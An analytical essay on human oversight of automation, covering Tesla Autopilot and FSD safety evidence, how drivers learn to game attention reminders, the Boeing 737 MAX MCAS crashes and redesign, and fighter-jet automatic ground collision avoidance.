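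NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) that it had counted 20 crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override of Autosteer. NHTSA listed no injuries.

Those 20 crashes prove that the recall had not eliminated the problem, though it may still have reduced it. They happened within about four and a half months, a much lower rate than the 216 crashes of the same three types that NHTSA had counted in roughly the year to August 2023. The recall may not explain the difference, because the count of 20 was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and nobody had published how far they drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage, week by week, for cars with and without the update.

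The agency's test centre also compared cars before and after the update with the cabin camera covered, and could not find any difference in when the warnings began. This result is narrow, since the camera may have made the warnings stricter when it could see the driver. But drivers can cover the camera, and for those who do, the update apparently did not make the first warning come any earlier.

NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query. It is therefore still unknown, at least outside Tesla and the agency, whether the recall reduced crashes.

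### What drivers learn from reminders

The evidence on how drivers respond to reminders is better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, ran two month-long studies with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and described both in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

In one study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car monitored attention only through a steering wheel sensor that detected turning force. If the sensor detected no force for a short time, the car displayed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could clear the alert by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial. If the driver did nothing, the alerts escalated until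 Autopilot stopped the car and could not be used again for the rest of the trip.

The 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. The drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent while the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent.

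The fall in escalations doesn't show that drivers became more attentive, although a carmaker could present it as a success. An escalation only means that the driver was slow to nudge the wheel, so someone who reads messages on a phone but nudges the wheel whenever the blue light flashes will never cause one. First reminders are not a good measure of attention either, because about half of them appeared when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. The researchers therefore had to watch drivers to find out what they were doing.

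The researchers found that drivers became less engaged over the month. During the alerts, and in the ten seconds before and after, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after an alert stopped. They had learned to use the reminder as a timer, much as the San Antonio driver's brief glances at the road kept resetting Ford's timer.

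The study gives a reason to doubt the effectiveness of Tesla's one-week suspension. Drivers let the warnings escalate to a lockout 16 times, but one driver accounted for 12 of these and three others for the remaining four. If three lockouts had earned a suspension, Tesla would have suspended only one of the 14 drivers and missed everyone who had learned to nudge the steering wheel in time. Tesla's actual rule may catch a few more, since frequent warnings can also count against a driver. With so few drivers, the exact percentages could easily have been different. The observations around alerts also do not cover the rest of each drive, and the study used the system as it was before the recall.

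In the other study, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system also required hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups: those who drove before either update, after an improvement to the steering, and after a further change to the attention reminders. All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. The first two groups were more distracted while using it in the second half of the month than in the first.

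Drivers in the third group, which had the updated reminders, did not get more distracted over the month, but they were already distracted more than 30 per cent of the time while using the system. The groups are not comparable, because the researchers had by then started to recruit only people who drove a lot on motorways, so this result does not show that reminders had failed again. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team could not tell whether the software changes caused the differences. Drivers may also have chosen to turn on Pilot Assist when the road was quiet and eating seemed safe.

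### Letting the driver steer

Carmakers could instead keep drivers physically involved through cooperative steering, which lets a driver move the car within its lane without switching the automation off. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow this. General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stop steering as soon as the driver steers, and the Tesla driver must then switch Autosteer back on.

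*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) describes Alexandra Mueller's survey of 1,260 regular users of these four systems. She showed them videos from the driver's seat of a car overtaking a pickup with a trailer. Compared with owners of the other two systems, owners of cooperative ones were 40 per cent less likely to say they would pass without touching the wheel when the trailer ran steadily along the lane line, and 48 per cent less likely when it weaved. They were also 26 to 29 per cent more likely to say they would steer away from the trailer.

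Mueller's explanation is that drivers hesitate to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time. Most owners thought their system was cooperative whether it was or not, so if the design influenced them, it did so through habit. The comparison was reasonably balanced, because each type included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel. But owners only said how they would respond to situations shown on video, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in ways unrelated to steering.

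If Mueller is right, Tesla's recall may have undermined its own aim. The optional setting made it much clearer to drivers that steering had switched Autopilot off, which should help prevent accidental overrides. But it did this by making steering switch off more of the system, so a driver who wanted to edge away from a lorry had even more to switch back on.

IIHS also rates the safeguards in partial automation. For a good rating, a system must monitor the driver's eyes and hands, give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of inattention, add a third or begin slowing within 20, and start an emergency slowdown within 35. It also must not run with seat belts undone or emergency braking off. In the first round, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, 2024) lists both Tesla systems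 as poor, but IIHS tested them on pre-recall software and said updates might change the ratings.

Ford's Mach-E was also rated poor, even though its attention reminders met every requirement and its monitoring came close. The monitoring did not detect when a driver's hands were holding a foam block the size of a phone. IIHS published that finding nine days after the Philadelphia crash. The ratings are useful for this kind of detail, but they assess design features, and nobody has yet shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

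### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Driver distraction might be acceptable if the automation prevented more crashes than the distraction caused. The IIHS study of Nissan and BMW cars that the NTSB cited looked for such a benefit. It followed earlier work on the same cars by IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI).

HLDI analysed insurance claims and found that vehicles with crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, had fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but adding partial automation brought no further significant reduction (IIHS, 2024). Claims are an imprecise measure of partial automation's effect because they include even minor scrapes in car parks. In 2021, interstate motorways carried 26 per cent of the miles Americans drove but had only 10 per cent of the crashes, so a real benefit on motorways could easily go unnoticed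 in the total.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), the IIHS study, used police reports from 17 states and counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, on the roads where drivers are most likely to use it. The Nissan results looked good at first. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with ProPILOT Assist had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring had 54 per cent fewer.

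Then Cicchino checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where few drivers would have the system on. The advantage was just as large there, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Headlights were one possible explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones and the differences were greatest in the dark. For BMW, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on any type of road.

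This check is a reason to be wary of simple comparisons between cars with and without a feature. It doesn't show that partial automation is useless, because neither Cicchino nor HLDI knew whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars were five to 11 years old when the results came out. The studies don't show that partial automation causes crashes either. The fairest reading is that drivers of these cars gained convenience but no measurable safety.

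### Tesla's replacement for Autopilot, and its own figures

Tesla has since stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States. Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* reports that they now come with adaptive cruise control only, and that buyers who want the car to steer must pay $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is still a Level 2 system, but it also makes turns, changes lanes and handles traffic lights in towns, so the driver has far more to supervise than on a motorway.

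FSD monitors the driver with the cabin camera and the steering-wheel sensor. It escalates its warnings and finally stops the car. Tesla describes this in *Article 39*, a set of studies covering data to the end of 2025, which it compiled to win exemptions from Europe's driver-assistance rules. Tesla asks to drop reminders to hold the wheel whenever the camera can see the driver. It also asks that FSD be allowed to start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, even while it is warning the driver about inattention.

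Tesla reports that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after a warning, and takes this as proof of "high driver attentiveness". The month-long Autopilot study should have taught carmakers not to draw that conclusion from a low warning rate. A camera-based check is much harder to pass than one using a steering-wheel sensor, but few warnings still show only that drivers passed the check. Fortune (2025) reported on Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's vision of owners typing behind the wheel, which is illegal in most of the United States.

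In March 2026, NHTSA stepped up an inquiry into nine FSD crashes, one of them fatal, in glare, dust and other conditions that impair cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system failed to detect that its cameras were impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Better driver monitoring would not solve this, because a driver who relies on the car to warn of impaired cameras learns of the problem too late. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

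Tesla's own collision figures are much more favourable. On every type of road, the company reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with emergency braking and similar features available. The comparison uses nearly two billion miles of FSD driving in North America in 2025.

In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal listed objections to the statistics that Tesla uses in public, drawing on a Reuters investigation:

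- Tesla compared its own crashes in which airbags went off with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a category that includes many milder crashes.
- It compared its fairly new cars with all American cars, which are older on average.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30.
- Its data come from the cars' own transmissions, which can fail in a severe crash.

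The first two objections undermine Tesla's claim that FSD is ten times safer than a human driver, but they do not affect the comparison between Teslas. The third may matter less than it seems. In NHTSA's detailed analysis of 55 crashes after an accidental override of Autosteer, 43 happened within five seconds of the override, so a five-second window would have included most of them. The fourth is harder to dismiss, because Tesla itself told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently.

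The larger difficulty is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla separates its figures by road type, which removes one bias, but concedes that it could not control for traffic, weather, darkness or the difficulty of the situation. If people drive by hand in snow and through roadworks, FSD will look safer than it is. A gap of 40 to 69 per cent is large enough that some of it may be real, but Cicchino's Nissan figures also looked impressive until she checked the roads where the system was hardly used. Tesla could publish similar checks.

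Whatever the true collision rate is, it reflects the car and its driver together, so the figures cannot show how the car would perform with nobody watching. Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low collision rates.

### Who takes the blame

The crashes that remain raise the question of who is blamed for them. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it tends to be the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. In her metaphor, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her examples include the control-room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

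Level 2 driving fits this pattern well because its definition includes the driver's responsibility. Tesla writes of the SAE levels that "the level is fundamentally a delineation of responsibility", and it has often cited its warnings to drivers when sued over serious crashes, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026).

A Florida jury considered that defence in a case about a 2019 crash. On 25 April that year, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Claims Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him. McGee admitted fault and settled separately (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*,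 2025).

In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Elish's argument fits this case only moderately well. McGee took most of the blame, but he did not shield the company, which was assigned a third of the fault and enormous damages. He is also a poor example of an operator without control, because he could have left the phone on the floor. It would have been strange for a jury to excuse him. Her argument applies better to the San Antonio driver, whose car gave him no alert in the last five seconds.

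Tesla's appeal against the $243 million Autopilot crash verdict was still pending in August 2026. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. That would be worrying for carmakers, but it would also be worrying if a company could defend its safeguards by pointing to its competitors', since 11 of the 14 systems that IIHS rated had poor ones. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to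 erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

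## Boeing 737 MAX: an override that depended on quick diagnosis

Airline pilots are much better placed to supervise automation than Tesla drivers are. They train in simulators, work in pairs and have written procedures for emergencies. Yet in October 2018 and March 2019, two crews lost control of Boeing 737 MAX airliners after a single faulty sensor on each aircraft activated a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). All 346 people on board died. The pilots had three ways to override MCAS, and another crew had used them to land one of the aircraft safely the day before it crashed.

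MCAS was conventional automation that applied fixed rules to sensor readings, without machine learning. It followed those rules on both flights.

### How MCAS worked

Two surfaces at the tail control whether an airliner's nose points up or down. The horizontal stabiliser is a small wing that tilts as a whole, and the elevator is a hinged flap along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevator by pushing or pulling the control column. They "trim" the aircraft by setting the stabiliser's angle so that the aircraft holds its course without any force on the column. If the stabiliser is badly out of position, they have to pull hard just to fly level.

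The 737 MAX is an older 737 design updated with larger engines. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during early design work that the new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was already high. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added MCAS, which pushed the nose back down by moving the stabiliser. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds.

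MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand and had retracted the flaps, the parts of the wing that extend for take-off and landing. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

Each activation could last about ten seconds. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the first one lasted nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). One unit is one degree, and 4 units is neutral. MCAS could move the stabiliser further nose-down than the pilots' trim switches, which stop at 3.85 units when the flaps are up.

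A pilot could stop MCAS only temporarily by pressing a trim switch. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that MCAS reset when the pilot released the switch, then moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the angle-of-attack reading was still high. This would make sense if the angle of attack really were still too high, but a broken sensor could give a high reading for the whole flight, so each correction by the pilot started the countdown to the next activation. MCAS also moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so incomplete corrections left the aircraft further and further out of trim (FAA, 2020).

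### Three ways to override it

Shneiderman treats the 737 MAX as the leading example of excessive automation, but on paper its pilots had plenty of control over MCAS.

The quickest override was electric trim. Switches on each pilot's control wheel ran the stabiliser's motor, and pressing them nose-up interrupted MCAS and reversed its nose-down trim.

To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to disconnect the stabiliser motor with two cutout switches between the seats. This also disabled their own electric trim, so they could move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel, which needed about 15 turns for each unit of trim.

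The order therefore mattered, because a crew that cut off the motor while the aircraft was badly out of trim had to wind the stabiliser back by hand while pulling on the column to keep the nose up. Restoring the trim electrically before cutting off the motor left little to do by hand.

### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On the first Lion Air flight, the left angle sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall from take-off to landing. The crew trimmed against several MCAS activations before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain switched off the trim motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off again. The crew trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight. They were probably able to turn it because they had kept correcting the trim electrically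 before they cut off the motor.

The next day, 29 October 2018, a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. They too countered MCAS with electric trim, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully reversed nearly all of the resulting trim movements, but not the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. The motor was still running at the end, so they had not used the cutout switches.

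Boeing had not told the pilots that MCAS existed. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, calls MCAS "undisclosed". On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add the symptoms to the flight manual and told pilots who encountered them to switch off the trim motor and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. Their flight, on 10 March 2019, lasted about six minutes. The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau and start when the left sensor failed, shortly after take-off.

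| Minutes and seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left sensor's reading jumps, soon reaching 74.5 degrees against about 15 on the right. The captain's column starts to shake |
| 1:16 | MCAS activates for nine seconds and moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 1:30 | The captain trims nose-up for about two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 1:38 | MCAS activates again. The captain trims nose-up for nine seconds, which cancels the second movement but not the first |
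| 1:54 | The first officer suggests the cutout switches and the captain agrees. The stabiliser is at 2.3 units and the speed is 332 knots |
| 1:59 | MCAS sends a third command, which has no effect because the motor is off |
| 2:37 | The aircraft passes 340 knots (630 km/h) and the overspeed warning starts |
| 3:10 | The first officer tries the hand wheel and reports that it is not working |
| 4:27 | The motor is back on. The crew make two very short nose-up trim inputs |
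| 4:37 | MCAS activates for about five seconds and moves the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1 |
| 5:00 | The recording stops with the aircraft more than 40 degrees nose-down at 500 knots |

The cutout switches blocked the third command, but they also left the stabiliser stuck far out of position. The pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) to stop the nose from dropping. They never said why they turned the motor back on, but the obvious reason is that neither the column nor the hand wheel was raising the nose enough. Turning it on broke the FAA's instruction to leave it off, but obeying that instruction would have left them with a wheel they could not turn. With the motor running, they could have held the trim switch for much longer than they did.

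### Why the hand wheel would not turn

When a pilot pulls on the column, the elevator pushes the stabiliser's screw mechanism against the direction the hand wheel has to move it. This force grows with airspeed. According to The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations*, pilots of the 737-200, an early model, learned in training that the wheel would not work in these conditions while they were pulling on the column.

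The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Interim report* (2020) describes tests on a Boeing rig that reproduces the forces on the wheel. The rig could not simulate an aircraft as far out of trim as flight 302, so the last figure in the table is Boeing's calculation, reported in Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*.

| Condition | Force needed on the wheel |
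|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 lb (4 kg) |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb (7 kg) |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb (10 kg) |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 lb (14 to 18 kg) |
| Flight 302: 340 knots, about 2.5 units out of trim | 42 to 53 lb (19 to 24 kg) |

The testers could not turn the wheel with one hand when it took 30 to 40 pounds of force, but they could with two. The first officer needed to turn it about 40 times against an even greater force.

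In a separate test, pilots in an Ethiopian Airlines training simulator set the stabiliser close to its position on flight 302, switched off the motor, and tried but failed to return to the airport using only the control column and the engines.

The aircraft hit the ground almost four minutes after MCAS first activated, whereas the BlueCruise drivers had only seconds. But the pilots had much less than four minutes to respond, because the hand wheel became too stiff to use while the aircraft was still climbing.

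### The assumption that pilots would react in seconds

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement, pull on the column, trim out the force straight away and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure. ThePrint reports that Boeing assumed pilots would take one second to recognise the failure and three more to react.

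On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determines how reliable the supporting equipment has to be, so the assumption about pilots helped justify relying on one sensor.

Boeing also judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than one, according to an international panel of regulators quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019). The article sets out the reasoning that if pilots always trim the aircraft fully after an activation, the next one starts from a safe position. But on flight 302, the captain's first correction reversed only 0.2 of the 2.5 units by which MCAS had moved the stabiliser.

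Boeing tested its assumptions in a flight simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and watched the nose drop. However, Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause this in a real aircraft, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that failure would set off.

The NTSB criticised this omission in September 2019. On all three flights, the faulty sensor had made the captain's column shake. It had also triggered the messages IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to work out speed and altitude. These messages mean that the captain's and first officer's readings differ, the first for airspeed and the second for altitude. The first Lion Air crew worked through three checklists, but only the one for a runaway stabiliser dealt with MCAS.

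The Ethiopian crew also had a caution light about the sensor's heating, and then "don't sink" warnings when MCAS pushed the nose down. After the overspeed warning began, they had alarms for both flying too fast and a stall, which usually means flying too slowly. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, believes the pilots probably never noticed the two disagreement messages, since neither mentioned them.

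No alarm identified MCAS. The turning trim wheel was a weak clue because another function, also found on older 737s, turns it during ordinary manual flight. The MAX was also supposed to display a message when the two angle sensors disagreed, but by mistake the message worked only if the airline had ordered an optional gauge.

According to the NTSB, the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely went through several activations before they understood what was happening. The NTSB did not find that Boeing had broken the rules, since FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry had already warned that the available methods of assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

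The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for every alert that a failure might trigger and to develop proper ways of testing how pilots respond. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. The agency drew a comparison with Air France Flight 447, one of Elish's examples, whose crew also received a series of failure messages that did not lead them to the cause.

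### How much the crews and the maintenance contributed

The Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS and the faulty sensor reading in their statement of probable cause, as reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The BEA, which had helped with the investigation, objected that the investigators had neglected the crew's part in the accident, especially in the 76 seconds before MCAS first activated.

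When the column started to shake, the pilots should have followed the stall procedure, which begins with switching off the autopilot and the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power. Instead, the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the autothrottle stayed on. The engines remained at take-off power for the whole flight, so the aircraft kept accelerating and the controls kept getting heavier. The BEA also notes that the captain used the electric trim too little, and that the first officer, who had only a few hundred flying hours, seemed overwhelmed.

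Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB as agreeing that correct use of electric trim would have reduced the forces on the controls. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, former US accident investigator John Lauber said the Ethiopian investigators should have looked harder at "why the flight crew failed to take meaningful action".

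The strongest of these criticisms concerns electric trim. The trim switch was working, and pilots in later simulator sessions found it instinctive to hold the switch until the column felt light. But those pilots were re-enacting a famous accident and already knew what was wrong with the aircraft.

The criticism about engine power is weaker. The sensor fault had prevented the autothrottle from reducing power normally, and the crew received no explicit alert about this. Slowing down also might not have freed the hand wheel. In the training simulator, pilots could not complete one turn of the wheel at 220 knots with the stabiliser at 2.5 units. This is because a slower aircraft needs the stabiliser set further nose-up, so it is further out of trim at the same setting.

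The first officer suggested using the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. The captain's conversion from the older 737 to the MAX was a computer-based course, and FlightGlobal reports that the Ethiopian investigators called Boeing's training for the conversion "inadequate". After the Lion Air crash, Ethiopian Airlines sent out the new information about MCAS through an electronic document system. According to the BEA, this gave the airline no way to check whether pilots had understood the information.

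Investigators in Indonesia divided the causes more widely, listing nine contributing factors. According to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*, they concluded that Boeing set the events in motion but that the crash would not have happened without the other failures. The replacement angle sensor was wrongly calibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody noticed when it was installed. After the flight that landed safely, the captain reported the disagreement messages and a warning light, but the defect entry was incomplete and the aircraft flew again with the same fault. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that the next crew communicated poorly and let calls from air traffic control distract them.

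The BEA is right that airlines lose useful lessons when crew performance is left out of the probable cause. But this does not justify Boeing's assumption about how crews would respond, which had to hold for ordinary crews on a bad day, including inexperienced ones. None of the three professional crews that faced the fault responded as Boeing expected. Comparing the two sensors already on board would have saved both aircraft, although better piloting might have as well.

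### The redesign

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing kept MCAS but changed its software so that a false activation is much less likely and less dangerous.

- MCAS now uses both angle sensors and does not activate because one of them is faulty. Boeing thereby accepts that a sensor failure may leave the aircraft without MCAS, which is much safer than having it act on a false reading.
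- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot do so again until the angle has returned to normal.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

Boeing also made the warning for disagreeing angle sensors standard, revised or added eight emergency procedures and expanded pilot training. Repairers must now check a sensor's calibration independently, and airlines had to test both sensors on every aircraft before it flew again. The FAA evaluated the new checklists and training with the authorities of Brazil, Canada and the European Union, according to the return-to-service directive posted by the FAA (2022).

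The most important change was that the FAA no longer allowed safe flight to depend on how quickly pilots carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. When Boeing and the FAA applied this requirement to the rest of the system, they found another possible computer failure that was extremely unlikely but would have needed a quick response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts off false commands to the stabiliser.

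The 737 MAX still has the hand wheel. FlightGlobal reports that the European regulator re-examined the forces needed to turn it and was satisfied that pilots could overcome any they would meet. The new procedures also include the advice that flying more slowly makes the wheel easier to turn. This is reasonable advice when the aircraft is only slightly out of trim, and the new limits on MCAS should keep it in that condition.

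### What the safety record can prove

Boeing promised that the software changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". In the first four years after airlines resumed flights in December 2020, no 737 MAX had a fatal crash. The most serious event was in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. Nobody died, and the cause was unrelated to MCAS.

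This record is encouraging, but fatal airliner crashes are so rare that a period without one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. As a rule of thumb, if *n* flights pass without a crash, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Three million safe flights would therefore be compatible with a rate of nearly one crash per million. The record also cannot be used to separate the effects of the new software from those of better training, better maintenance and all pilots now being aware of MCAS.

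Regulators could learn more from a few flights on which an angle sensor failed than from millions on which both sensors worked, because only a sensor failure tests the redesign. Of the three such flights described here, two crashed. If the risk were still two in three, the chance of five more sensor failures without a crash would be only 1 in 243.

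## Automatic collision avoidance: machines that override people

Xu's account of human-centred AI reserves final authority for a human. The MCAS case supports this principle, because one faulty sensor led the system to push the nose down against pilots who were trying to climb. But engineers build some automatic systems precisely because the person at the controls may fail to act or even be unconscious. Two such systems have records long enough to test the principle: one that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives, and automatic emergency braking in cars.

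### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Military pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. These crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). A cockpit warning is no use to a pilot who has blacked out. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total time out of action after such a blackout at 28 seconds. An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second loses 2.8 kilometres of height in that time.

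The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014 and began fitting it to the F-35 in 2019. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL Project, describes open-source versions for other aircraft and divides the design into a monitor and a controller. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and looks up the height of the ground along it in a stored terrain map. If a collision is about to happen, the controller flies the aircraft away from the ground.

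The monitor must predict the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. As long as that path clears the ground with room to spare, the monitor can wait. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the F-16 system acts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until it is clear.

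Engineers call an unnecessary or early recovery a "nuisance". Altunkaya and Özkol define the ideal timing with an equation, which in words is:

smallest distance from the ground during the recovery = safety buffer.

A distance larger than the buffer means the system took over while the pilot still had time to act, and a smaller one means the recovery began too late. The recovery must also use the strongest control input allowed, because a gentle recovery has to begin sooner.

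A simple calculation that leaves out the roll shows that a jet diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots (740 km/h) loses about 140 metres while pulling out at 5 g, and about 540 metres at 2 g. The harder pull lets the system wait almost four seconds longer, and by then a pilot who is awake and sees the ground will normally have pulled up.

In May 2016, a student pilot with the call sign Ocho blacked out in a hard turn over the American south-west. Thuloweit reports that the student woke to hear his instructor, flying another F-16, telling him to recover. He saw the ground approaching fast and started to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already begun rolling the aircraft upright.

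The pilot gets control back when the aircraft is clear of the ground. The F-35 version prompts the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot does not respond, according to Aerospace Testing International. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes an override function that lets the pilot cancel a recovery. For light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a report for the FAA, call for a disconnect that gives the pilot manual control immediately. They expect this to be the same control that switches off the autopilot.

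### Why avoiding collisions comes last

The FAA VAIL Project ranks the requirements for Auto GCAS, and avoiding the ground is only the third.

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make flying more dangerous. If it cannot verify what its sensors report about the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent. Pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and an unexpected pull-up can distract or disorient them.
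3. *Avoid ground collisions.* If it is unclear whether the danger is real or whether a recovery would help, the system does nothing.

This order means giving up some rescues, but it makes sense because an aircraft whose Auto GCAS has switched off is about as safe as one that never had it, provided the pilot was not relying on it. MCAS had no equivalent of the first rule.

The second rule is harder to satisfy in light aircraft, whose autopilots generally command less than 2 g, but these slower aircraft can turn tightly, so the controller can choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. LeClair and colleagues tested a prototype for 61 hours over 53 flights. It produced few nuisances and avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. The researchers accept that any such system has some chance of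 causing a crash, and want regulators to weigh that chance against the deaths the system would prevent.

### Counting the pilots saved

The latest official count, which AFRL does not date, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. An earlier AFRL article reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020.

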